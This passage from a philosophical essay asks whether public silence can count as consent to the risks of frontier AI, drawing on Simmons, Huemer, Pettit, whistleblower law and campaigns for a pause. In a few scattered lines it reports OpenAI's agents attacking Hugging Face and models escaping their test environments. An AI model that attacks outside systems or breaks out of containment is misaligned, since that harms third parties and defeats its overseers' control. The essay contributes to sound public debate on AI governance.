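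OpenAI's stated purpose was to be transparent, and it did not claim to be running an objection period. In these posts, it told the public more than developers usually do before a release. But anyone who claims that silence was consent has to identify such a period, and this is one of the best candidates.

### Whether any law requires notice

The laws now in force in the main AI-producing countries do not give the public a notice period before a release. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also publish a report on each new model, but can do so on the day of release. New York's law, which applies from January 2027, has the same timing, "before or concurrently with" deployment, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

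Regulators receive more information. California already requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and New York will ask for similar ones. The EU's AI Act makes developers notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold for systemic risk, and China requires companies to file public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam reports in *United States* that none has become law.

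Notice to a regulator can protect people, but it can't turn their silence into consent, because they don't know what the regulator knows. A law can also require notice to the people affected. In England, a homeowner who wants a larger rear extension than the ordinary rules allow can apply to the council, which writes to the neighbours and gives them at least 21 days to object. The building can go ahead if nobody objects; otherwise the council considers how badly the extension would affect the people next door.

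### Asking again

If a developer did all this properly for one model, with a notice, a month to reply and a fixed end date, it would have permission for that model only. Simmons's chairman likewise gained the right to move one meeting, and he would have to ask again to move the next.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company held it back because it "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the public deserved as long to consider a new model as governments had to consider the health amendments, the period for considering GPT-6 Astra would still have been open when the third or fourth successor arrived.

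If five companies each released four models a year, people would get 20 notices a year and would soon stop reading them. An owner who ignores ballots about the lobby carpet is unlikely to read these either. Silence would become weaker evidence of consent as developers sent more notices.

One option is to ask for consent again only when the risk changes materially. Surgeons similarly don't seek fresh consent for a different brand of stitches. OpenAI's thresholds would give an approximate schedule, since the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and reached Critical in September. But OpenAI writes the thresholds itself, and it said in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Each release below the next threshold also carries some risk, and those risks add up.

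Alternatively, a developer could ask for permission that expires. Just as the chairman might propose holding every meeting on Tuesdays until June, a developer might ask to train and release models of a stated kind for a year. People would have one proposal to consider and one deadline for objecting, and they could refuse to renew the permission when it expired. They would need to know roughly how much risk the whole year involved, and the permission wouldn't cover a model that turned out far more capable than the proposal described.

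### Taking consent back

Consent is an act, not an attitude, so a change of heart alone does not cancel it. Whether people can take it back depends partly on what they permitted. A woman who lets her neighbour park in her drive can normally withdraw permission a month later, but if she lets him cut down her oak, she can't withdraw it once the tree is down.

The treaties differ in how far they let a state change its mind. A state can leave the ship-safety convention after five years as a member by giving a year's notice. A state that missed the deadline on the health amendments can't reject them later, though it can propose new ones.

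AI models resemble the drive in some ways and the tree in others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy, and the company can't recall it. Using one model to build the next is also hard to reverse. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Switching those models off now would not undo their part in Astra.

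A person needs more time to object, and a clearer warning that the period is ending, if she can't change her mind after the deadline. People who had accepted a risk of human extinction could withdraw their consent only while extinction could still be prevented.

### When nobody can name the last moment

A deadline only has to fall before it is too late for an objection to make a difference. If the chairman must confirm the room by Friday, he can close the question on Wednesday.

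In the AI case, nobody knows when the period for objecting ends. It might end when a training run begins, when a model escapes during a test, or years later, when a company hands its research over to its models. OpenAI took a week to learn of the attack by its own agents, so if that attack had made it too late to object, the company would not have known at the time.

Developers could deal with this uncertainty by holding the objection period early, just as caretakers close a frozen lake early because they can't tell which day the ice will stop bearing a skater's weight. Holding it before training would leave the widest margin, but people would be answering a question about a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer could narrow that question by saying in advance which test results would make it stop, and ask again when the results came in.

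OpenAI already reviews the evidence before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and it could take objections at both points. If it published the evidence and allowed 30 days for objections each time, plus another 30 days before training, the periods would total 90 days for each model. That is longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would slow the schedule even if the periods for different models overlapped.

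Without a deadline, a person who has not objected may not have answered yet. She would be wise to object while she can, as Austria did, because nobody will tell her when it becomes too late. If she delays, she may be imprudent, but the developer still can't say she agreed.

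## What it costs to object

Austria could reject the health amendments while it made up its mind because rejecting them did it almost no harm. The advice to object early is much less useful to people who would suffer for objecting. Simmons's condition 5 for tacit consent, that objecting must not be extremely detrimental to the objector, addresses their situation.

If board members can object only by cutting off an arm, or by resigning and losing their company benefits, the method is unreasonable as well as ruinous, so condition 4 fails too. To separate the consequences of objecting from the method, Simmons makes Chairman Jones the local magistrate. Members can now object by raising a hand, but Jones dismisses and imprisons everyone who does. Members who are merely nervous about speaking to Jones face no comparable harm.

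### Silence under threat

Suppose a director says nothing when Jones asks for objections because he fears prison. Simmons prefers to say that the director did not consent, rather than that he gave real consent that does not bind him. Either way, the director may stay at home on Tuesday, and Jones has no right to complain.

American contract law uses both descriptions. If somebody physically forces a man's hand to sign, there is no contract. If the man signs because of a threat, there is usually a contract, but he can cancel it. The difference matters once the threat is over, because he may lose the right to cancel if he doesn't use it within a reasonable time. If the director's silence worked like the second contract, he might have to speak up as soon as Jones stopped being a magistrate. On Simmons's preferred description, there is nothing to cancel, and any later silence would count only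 if somebody asked him again. This seems the better rule for silence, because a person who kept quiet, unlike one who signed a contract, may not know that anyone recorded his consent.

### How bad is too bad

The American philosopher Joseph Tussman thought a choice could be free even if the alternative was quite unpleasant. He had in mind a state that formally asks its residents to accept its authority or leave. Emigration is a burden, but Tussman thought anyone who calls the choice involuntary for that reason confuses "convenience with necessity".

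Simmons replies that a choice may be voluntary in some sense and still not be a sign of consent. A prisoner may be able to get himself moved to a hospital by wounding himself badly with a knife, but we would not say that he freely chooses to remain in prison. David Hume had made a similar point about a passenger who can leave a ship only by leaping into the sea. Simmons acknowledges that a state could make emigration easier by paying poor people's fares, but emigrants would still leave home, family and friends behind. He calls this a "disaster", if only a small one, and thinks it may be enough to violate condition 5 for most people, even though it is not as bad as losing an arm.

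It is still unclear how bad the consequences of speaking must be to make silence involuntary. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, considers silence involuntary when speaking risks unreasonable consequences. He counts death and the destruction of a career as unreasonable and a mild rebuke from friends as reasonable, but leaves open where to draw the line between them. The harm need not fall on the speaker, since a critic of a dictatorship may keep quiet to protect her family. The danger need not be real either, if it is reasonable to believe in it. A man who stays silent at gunpoint does so against his will even if the gun turns out to be a replica. Elford takes no position on fears that are both mistaken and unreasonable.

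The stakes also seem to matter, in two ways. If a woman stays silent about a risk to her children's lives to avoid a frown, she probably isn't very worried about the risk, so the frown does little to weaken her silence as evidence of what she thinks. But we also expect people to be freer from pressure when they give up something important. A surgeon shouldn't sigh at a patient who hesitates over an operation, though a chairman may sigh at a member who objects to meeting on Tuesday. If a developer imposed penalties for objecting to a risk of human extinction, even fairly small ones would be troubling.

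### Tolerance and protection

The philosopher Philip Pettit examines what lets people show approval by saying nothing in *Two Concepts of Free Speech*, which develops an argument he first made in *Enfranchising Silence* (1994). The argument depends on a distinction between speech that nobody hinders and speech that the law protects. Pettit imagines a society whose upper class can silence anyone in the lower class but is too indulgent to do it. Members of the lower class can say whatever they like, but only while the upper class remains indulgent.

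When a member of the lower class says nothing about a proposal, nobody can tell whether she is happy with it or worried about using up the goodwill she depends on. If laws and social norms protected her, fear would be a poor explanation of her silence, and others could presume that she was content. Pettit concludes that without such protection the powerful can interpret people's silence however they wish. His examples are North Korea, China under Mao and Nazi Germany, where most people did not dare to speak and the authorities could present their silence as acquiescence or even adulation.

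He adds that protection makes people responsible for their silence, so someone who could safely have spoken can be blamed for keeping quiet to please the majority. This fits Simmons's view that nervousness about the chairman is no excuse.

Pettit's presumption of contentment is probably too generous, though. Legal protection makes fear a less likely explanation for silence, but even in the freest countries people are silent about most things because they have never thought about them, and those who are content may never have been asked. His argument is therefore better at showing when silence cannot count as consent than when it does. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has also stressed that legal protection does not make objecting equally easy for everybody.

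### Fear of standing alone

People may keep quiet even where the law protects them, because they don't want to be the odd one out. Those who think that most others disagree with them say less, so their view seems rarer than it is, and others who share it become more reluctant to speak. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a "spiral of silence". She developed the idea from research on the West German election of 1965, according to the Middle Tennessee State University article *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*.

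*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes and colleagues, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that people were more willing to express a political opinion when they thought others shared it, but the correlation was only 0.10. If half of a group thought they had support and half of the group spoke up, that correlation would mean that about 55% of those who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of the rest. The correlation was 0.34 when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly, which would make the split 67% to 33%.

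Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, found a larger effect online. They surveyed members of 12 political communities on Reddit about topics that members considered acceptable to discuss but likely to cause disagreement. People who thought they were in the minority said nothing 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. The second group must therefore have kept quiet fairly often too, so fear can't be the whole explanation. Most of these studies measure what people believe about others' opinions rather than how afraid they are. In an experiment for a 2025 thesis, Juncosa measured fear of isolation directly and found no significant link with willingness to speak.

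None of this research was about frontier AI, but the effect could easily occur there. If the YouGov survey is right, about half of Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity. Someone who shares that fear may still expect her friends to laugh at her for saying so, and the spiral depends on that expectation, whether or not it is accurate. Being laughed at is not extremely detrimental, so if somebody had properly asked for her consent, her embarrassed silence would count as consent. But people's silence about the risk in ordinary conversation doesn't show that they are happy with it.

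### Citizens who may say what they like

Condition 5 is most likely to be satisfied in countries with free speech, where most people can object to AI with little effort or risk. A Canadian who writes to her member of parliament asking for a halt to frontier AI spends an evening on it and may have to put up with a few jokes. The police will not visit her, and the company she criticises will probably never hear of it.

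Objecting can put some people's jobs at risk. The First Amendment to the US constitution restrains the government, not private employers, and in most states an employer can dismiss a worker for what she says in public. A saleswoman at a firm that has staked its future on AI might reasonably keep her views to herself. But she can still object without that risk by voting, or by writing to a politician without telling her boss.

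The case against consent in these countries therefore has to rest mainly on the other conditions.

### Citizens whose governments punish dissent

Many of the people whom AI might kill do not live in free countries. In recent years, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has classed countries with only about a fifth of the world's population as free, and countries with roughly two fifths as not free.

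These governments don't punish every complaint about AI. A Russian who attacks OpenAI on social media is probably in no danger, and Chinese scientists and officials discuss catastrophic risks quite openly. Pettit would reply that these critics are tolerated but not protected. A Chinese engineer who criticises American laboratories may be judged disloyal if he later makes the same argument about a Chinese company his government favours. He can't know in advance where the limit is, so a cautious person will stay well short of it.

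The penalties are also heavier for objections that might attract notice, such as organising a march or founding a group. Elford's point about reasonable fear applies here, because people in such countries have good reason to expect trouble even when none would have come. Anyone who claims that silence is consent would have to accept that most of these people have not consented, though they would still bear the risk from frontier AI.

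### People who work at the companies

Employees of AI companies know more than almost anyone about what those companies are building, so their silence could be unusually informative if they were free to speak. In May 2024 it emerged that many former OpenAI employees were not free to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, and Willison (2024) quotes her description of it. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

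Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused OpenAI's terms and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch 2026). He said this was about 85% of his family's net worth. Simmons had imagined a board whose members could object only by resigning and forfeiting their benefits, and 45 years later OpenAI's terms came close to that. Someone who would lose most of what he owns by speaking has a strong reason to stay silent whether or not he accepts the risks of AI, even if, as Tussman might say, a skilled engineer who loses $2 million is still better off than most people.

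In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that former employees' silence was voluntary. They had a document stating that they could lose the equity, so their fear was reasonable even if nobody would have acted on it. Like Pettit's lower class, they relied on the goodwill of someone who kept the power to hurt them.

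OpenAI soon gave up most of that power. It apologised and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released people from existing bans, unless the company had made the same promise in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this released most of them. An outsider may therefore still not know whether a particular former employee who is silent about OpenAI is free to criticise it. And people who keep a promise not to criticise a company have agreed only to be quiet, which is different from agreeing to a risk of death.

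Current employees may risk their jobs by objecting. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. The executive's coworkers can't rule it out either, and may decide to say less.

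Lawmakers have begun to reduce these costs:

- California's AI safety law bars retaliation against some employees who report catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. It now covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.
- New York's attorney general invited AI workers in September 2026 to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says that they can do this anonymously.
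- A bill in Congress would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through in late September, but it had not passed by early November.
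- The British government is asking whether its whistleblowing law should cover AI risks. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) explains that the present list of wrongdoing includes things like crimes and breaches of legal obligations.

These measures mostly protect people who report facts to the right official. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) objects that American workers lose protection if they take a warning to the wrong audience. An engineer who thinks her company should not be building such models may have no violation to report, because building them is legal. She wants to object publicly, and the laws do little to protect her. Reporting anonymously is safer, but then outsiders cannot count her among the objectors.

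Some insiders do speak out. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, published a worried resignation letter in February 2026, seven months before Jacob Coxon's. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic and talks openly about the chance that AI will kill everyone. So not every employee who keeps quiet is afraid. But Anthropic's own leaders also warn of catastrophe, and an employee who repeats the warning takes less of a risk than one who tells the company to stop.

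### Activists

People who campaign against AI companies have faced legal demands as well as jokes. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its change of corporate structure, OpenAI served subpoenas for documents on several nonprofits that had criticised it. One went to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena covered private messages about California's AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

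Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said that insurers refused to cover it because of its subpoena. Losing insurance and paying lawyers could cripple a group with a handful of staff, which seems a plausible case of extremely detrimental consequences. The people subpoenaed objected anyway, so they can't be said to have consented. The subpoenas matter to consent because of the people who saw them and decided not to start a group of their own. But an ordinary person writing to a newspaper has no good reason to expect a subpoena.

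Prosecutions are a weaker example of a penalty for objecting. In San Francisco, police arrested members of a group called Stop AI who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors charged several of them. The charges were for blocking the doors, not for objecting to AI, and the protesters could have stood on the pavement with a placard without being charged.

### Saying no and living without AI

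The cost of objecting to AI is different from the cost of doing without it, though the two are easy to confuse. A person who gave up AI might lose her job or fall behind colleagues who kept using it. Someone with an incurable disease might lose his best hope of a cure if development stopped. Because these costs can be enormous, a critic might conclude that nobody is free to refuse.

But Condition 5 can't be about every loss that follows from a refusal. A patient who turns down a life-saving operation will die, yet her agreement to it counts as consent. By refusing, she would lose only what the surgeon was offering. If Hume's poor peasant had to emigrate to avoid the government's authority, he would lose things the government never gave him, such as his friends and his language. This suggests that refusing is too burdensome when it takes away much that the person already had, or when somebody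 attaches a penalty to it. The sick man who stays silent because he wants the cure has a reason to accept the risk, and nobody would punish him for refusing.

The worker can object without giving up AI. She can use the software her employer requires and still write to her senator about frontier AI, just as a director can vote against the Tuesday meeting and then attend it. If she could object only by refusing to use AI, she could lose her job, and she would be in the peasant's position. That is another reason to reject the argument that using a chatbot amounts to consent.

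## Whether an objection would change anything

A worker who could write to her senator about frontier AI at no risk to herself may still decide that there is no point. Simmons's five conditions don't cover this. Suppose the chairman has already booked the room for Tuesday, and everyone on the board knows that he won't change his mind. He asks for objections anyway, out of politeness, gives people plenty of time and would never punish anyone for speaking. The members keep quiet because objecting would change nothing. Conditions 2 to 5 clearly hold, and the chairman could claim that condition 1 holds too, since he asked.

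Simmons might reply that consent is not "appropriate" once the chairman has made the decision. That would be a fair reading of condition 1, but he doesn't spell it out, while another American philosopher, Michael Huemer, does.

### Huemer's rules

Huemer (2013), in *The Problem of Political Authority*, argues that governments have no right to command people that a private person would lack. One defence of their authority is the social contract, a supposed agreement in which citizens promise to obey and the state promises to protect them. Huemer replies that citizens have made no valid agreement of this kind, because valid agreements satisfy four rules:

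- People have a reasonable way of opting out.
- Explicit dissent overrides alleged implicit consent.
- An action communicates agreement only if the person believed that nobody would impose the arrangement on him if he did not take that action.
- The obligations are mutual and conditional, so each side's duties depend on the other side doing its part.

The rule about opting out largely overlaps with Simmons's two conditions on freedom, though Huemer adds that people must not have to give up anything they have a right to. The rule about mutual obligations concerns contracts more than consent in general. A woman who lets her neighbour park in her drive may get nothing in return, but she has still consented.

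Huemer's rule about dissent matters because defenders of tacit consent seldom rely on silence alone. They also point to things people do, such as living in a country or using a chatbot. If they relied only on silence, the rule would add nothing, since a person who objects is not silent and Simmons would not say she had consented. Suppose a woman signs a petition against building superintelligence and later asks a chatbot to draft an email. Under Huemer's rule, using the chatbot doesn't override the objection she made by signing.

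Dissent overrides other signs of agreement only if it comes while the other party can still act on it. A diner who tells the waiter while ordering that he won't pay has not agreed to pay, and the waiter can decline to serve him. If he says so after eating, he is too late. AI raises a further problem, because a developer can't exempt one objector from a risk of extinction the way a waiter can withhold one customer's meal.

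### Imposing the arrangement anyway

Huemer's rule about imposition applies directly to the chairman who has already booked the room. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book, Huemer applies the rule to the state, arguing that almost everyone knows it will impose the same laws and taxes on them whether or not they object, so their failure to object does not imply agreement. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2013), he compares people who think otherwise to the leader of a protection racket who claims that his victims agreed to pay him by living in their own houses.

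He words the rule in two ways. In the summary of his argument, the person must have believed that the arrangement depended on his action. In the passage that the Cato Institute quotes, it is enough that others can reasonably assume he believed it. The two versions give different results for a director who wrongly thinks that the room is already booked when the chairman is sincerely asking. The director has not agreed under the first version, but he probably has under the second, because the chairman had good reason to think that he took the question as sincere. Simmons and Edward disagree about the daydreamer for similar reasons. The choice of version hardly matters for AI, since people have good reason to think that their objections won't stop anything, and developers know it.

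The rule that consent counts only if an objection would have changed something is too broad if it covers every kind of agreement. A young man who knows that the army is about to conscript him may volunteer a week earlier because he wants to serve. The army would have taken him anyway, but his signature still shows that he agreed to join. Silence can't show agreement when people think that objecting is useless, because they will be silent whether they agree or not.

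### How much silence reveals

Suppose 200 people have heard a warning about AI, and 100 of them approve of what the developers are doing while 100 disapprove. Speaking up seems pointless, so 95 of those who approve and 90 of those who disapprove keep quiet. If we pick one of the 185 silent people at random, the chance that she approves is 95/185, or about 51%, compared with 50% for someone picked from all 200.

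More generally, let *p* be the share of people who approve, *a* the chance that someone who approves stays silent, and *d* the chance that someone who disapproves does. The chance that a silent person approves is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table uses invented percentages, with half of the people approving in each case.

| Situation | Silent among those who approve | Silent among those who disapprove | Chance that a silent person approves |
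|---|---|---|---|
| Objections usually work | 99% | 10% | 91% |
| Objecting is a nuisance | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Objecting seems futile | 95% | 90% | 51% |

When objecting seems futile, silence is weak evidence of approval, whatever share of people approve to begin with. If 30% approve, learning that someone is silent raises the chance that she approves from 30% to 31%.

Counting the silent doesn't help much either. With the percentages in the last row, 95% of people would be silent if everyone approved and 90% if everyone disapproved. A defender of the developers therefore shows little by pointing out that more than nine people in ten have said nothing, since we would see that at almost any level of public support. To estimate approval from silence, the defender would need to know both percentages very precisely.

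The calculation concerns attitudes, so even a result of 99% would mean only that a silent person was very probably content. The directors who keep quiet about the booked room might all be happy with Tuesday, but none of them has given the chairman permission, because he was not going to wait for it. Futility therefore weakens the claim of consent both because it makes silence poor evidence of approval and because it leaves people with no real question to answer.

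### Calls for public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control and the work has "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Susan Rice, a former national security official, and the actor Stephen Fry.

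The demand for buy-in reverses the usual default, under which developers go ahead unless somebody stops them. Silence now helps developers, but under a ban of this kind it would leave the ban in place. The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. A vote would come closer to consent than a poll, since even strong support in a poll would show only an attitude.

In the first poll, the institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either banned outright or suspended until somebody proves it safe (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An advocacy group commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, about 166 million American adults agree with the general idea of the statement.

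Far fewer people signed it. The statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015, probably a later count. Even if all 134,015 were American adults, fewer than one in 1,200 of the Americans who agreed would have signed. Most of the others had probably never heard of the statement, and some of those who had must have doubted that a signature would help. By this measure, more than 99.9% of the people who disapproved were silent, so the table's assumption of 90% makes silence more informative than it would be at the measured rate.

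The ban did not happen. In March 2026 *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from a coalition of organisations, repeated the demand for scientific consensus and public buy-in, and the companies kept building more capable models. People who had signed in October bore the same risk as those who hadn't, just as a citizen who renounces the social contract still owes taxes.

### Objections from inside the companies

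The best-known appeal of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from people who build the technology. Published on 28 July, it warns of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates beyond our ability" to understand or control AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. Willison counted 1,324 signatories within a few days, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

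We shouldn't count all the signatories as dissenters. They want somebody to create a way to slow or stop AI development in case the world needs one, but the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A person can sign it and still think the present level of risk is acceptable, and some of the signatories run the companies that impose that risk.

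OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for tools that could slow AI "so society can prepare". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by the time the article appeared. On the day of the letter, Sam Altman said in a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around these new capability levels".

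Slowing down so that society can prepare might save a great many lives, but it doesn't involve asking society whether it agrees. Similarly, if a company upstream is raising its dam, a town may have time to build a flood wall without ever being asked whether it agrees to the higher dam.

The letter also gives ordinary people a reason to think that objecting is futile, because it says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. If that is right, a developer couldn't satisfy Huemer's rule about imposition even if it wanted to. It could promise to stop if enough people objected, but its rivals would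 carry on and the public would face much the same risk.

Politicians have been in a similar position. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws publicly called on the laboratories to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. So a citizen who writes to her state representative may reach someone who supports her but is himself writing to the companies.

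### Objections since October 2026

The appeals have become more frequent and more specific. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in October 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. They wanted developers to test models without access to outside networks and under independent supervision. They also asked for a register of serious cybersecurity incidents that would eventually be public. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, answered that the EU's AI Act already gave enough protection. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, called the incidents behind the letter engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence.

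In November, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Protesters gathered at Anthropic the same month. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, mentions the protest and also reports Anthropic's stock market debut and new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

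Some of the industry's leaders have since moved towards what the July signatories wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei set out in December what he thinks AI legislation should include, and OpenAI had by then agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form.

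These proposals and partial measures suggest that objections can affect what the leaders of AI companies say they want, particularly when some of the objectors are their own senior staff. A member of the public would still struggle to name a frontier model that a company cancelled because people like her objected.

### Objections and accidents

Development slowed for a while in 2026, but this is weak evidence that objections work. OpenAI announced on 18 August, three weeks after the employees' letter, that it had paused some training. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, before the letter appeared, and the attack is a much more likely cause than the letter.

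The sequence of events supports this. The Statement on Superintelligence had been public for almost nine months when the attack happened, and no large developer seems to have stopped training because of the statement. OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of the attack. The July letter hadn't asked for a pause, so OpenAI wasn't granting its request. OpenAI also kept its largest run on hold while it tightened its safety rules, as one would expect of a company responding to an accident.

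Accidents also seem to have caused many of the objections. Altman said in July that the models' escape was fuelling "long term questions" about the pace of progress. A professor in Toronto said worries about models breaking out of their test environments had directly prompted the October letter. Because accidents led to both objections and pauses, we would expect the two to occur together even if the objections had no effect.

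The signatures may still have had some effect. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote beside his that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. If every laboratory knows that the others' staff would welcome a slowdown, the next accident may lead to a joint pause instead of a pause at one company. That is a reason to sign such letters, but it doesn't make silence more informative, because someone who thinks only accidents change anything has no reason to write to anybody.

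### A veto for everyone

In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority*, one critic answers that if Huemer's arguments show that people haven't tacitly agreed to their government, they show equally that people haven't tacitly agreed to anyone's property. In the critic's example, John sells something to Reba, and Sarah then has a duty not to interfere with the sale, though she never agreed to it and may never have heard of it.

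This shows that people live with many arrangements nobody asked them to agree to, and that some of these may be justified anyway, but it doesn't show that Sarah consented to anything. A developer could therefore admit that the public's silence was not consent and argue that large undertakings never have everyone's consent.

The developer would have some support from philosophers who study technological risk. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to fields such as engineering and land use fail because the concept does not suit decisions that deal with affected people as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that in medicine the requirement gives one non-expert a veto, even against the will of many expert physicians. That veto is tolerable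 largely because the surgeon can still operate on everyone else when one patient refuses. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a doctor typically deals with one patient at a time.

If everyone on Earth had a veto, they would stop nearly anything. Even if a project were so harmless that only one person in a billion would refuse it, we would expect eight refusals among eight billion people. If people decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is *e*<sup>−8</sup>, or about one in 3,000. Someone would have vetoed vaccination campaigns, power stations and the internet.

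Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, says a procedure without a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so it would be wrong to call it informed consent. On this view, a developer can claim the public's informed consent only by allowing a veto, which would almost certainly stop the project.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong finds the same dilemma in proposals to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Häggström thinks this may be the closest parallel to superhuman AI in the literature, since both could affect practically everyone. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. That qualification is realistic, because nobody could opt out of a change in the climate and future generations couldn't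 be asked.

Wong considers whether a weaker kind of consent would be enough, such as consent inferred from the risks people already accept. If people drive cars and live near chemical plants, perhaps they have in effect accepted any technology that is no more dangerous. He objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, which is unavailable when nobody knows the probabilities, and that it would let whoever controlled the measure decide for everyone else. Both objections apply to frontier AI, where expert estimates of the chance of extinction range from nearly zero to 99%.

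He himself suggests that the demand for everyone's express consent comes from a particular ideal of democracy, in which people take part directly in decisions. Someone who believes in representative government may think it enough that legitimate institutions decide. That seems right as an account of legitimacy. Parliaments approve airports over the objections of people who live near the runway, and the result can be fair. But those people have not consented to the noise, and it would be better to say that the parliament had authority to overrule them. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) say openly in *Earned Consent* that the consent of states and citizens to solar geoengineering is not absolute and can be overridden, which is a claim about when consent is unnecessary.

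### Deciding together

Häggström's answer to the dilemma is collective consent, which he would seek through elections fought on AI risk. He thinks the companies need it even if nobody dies, because success would transform every part of society and disrupt the whole labour market. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly calls for strong public buy-in.

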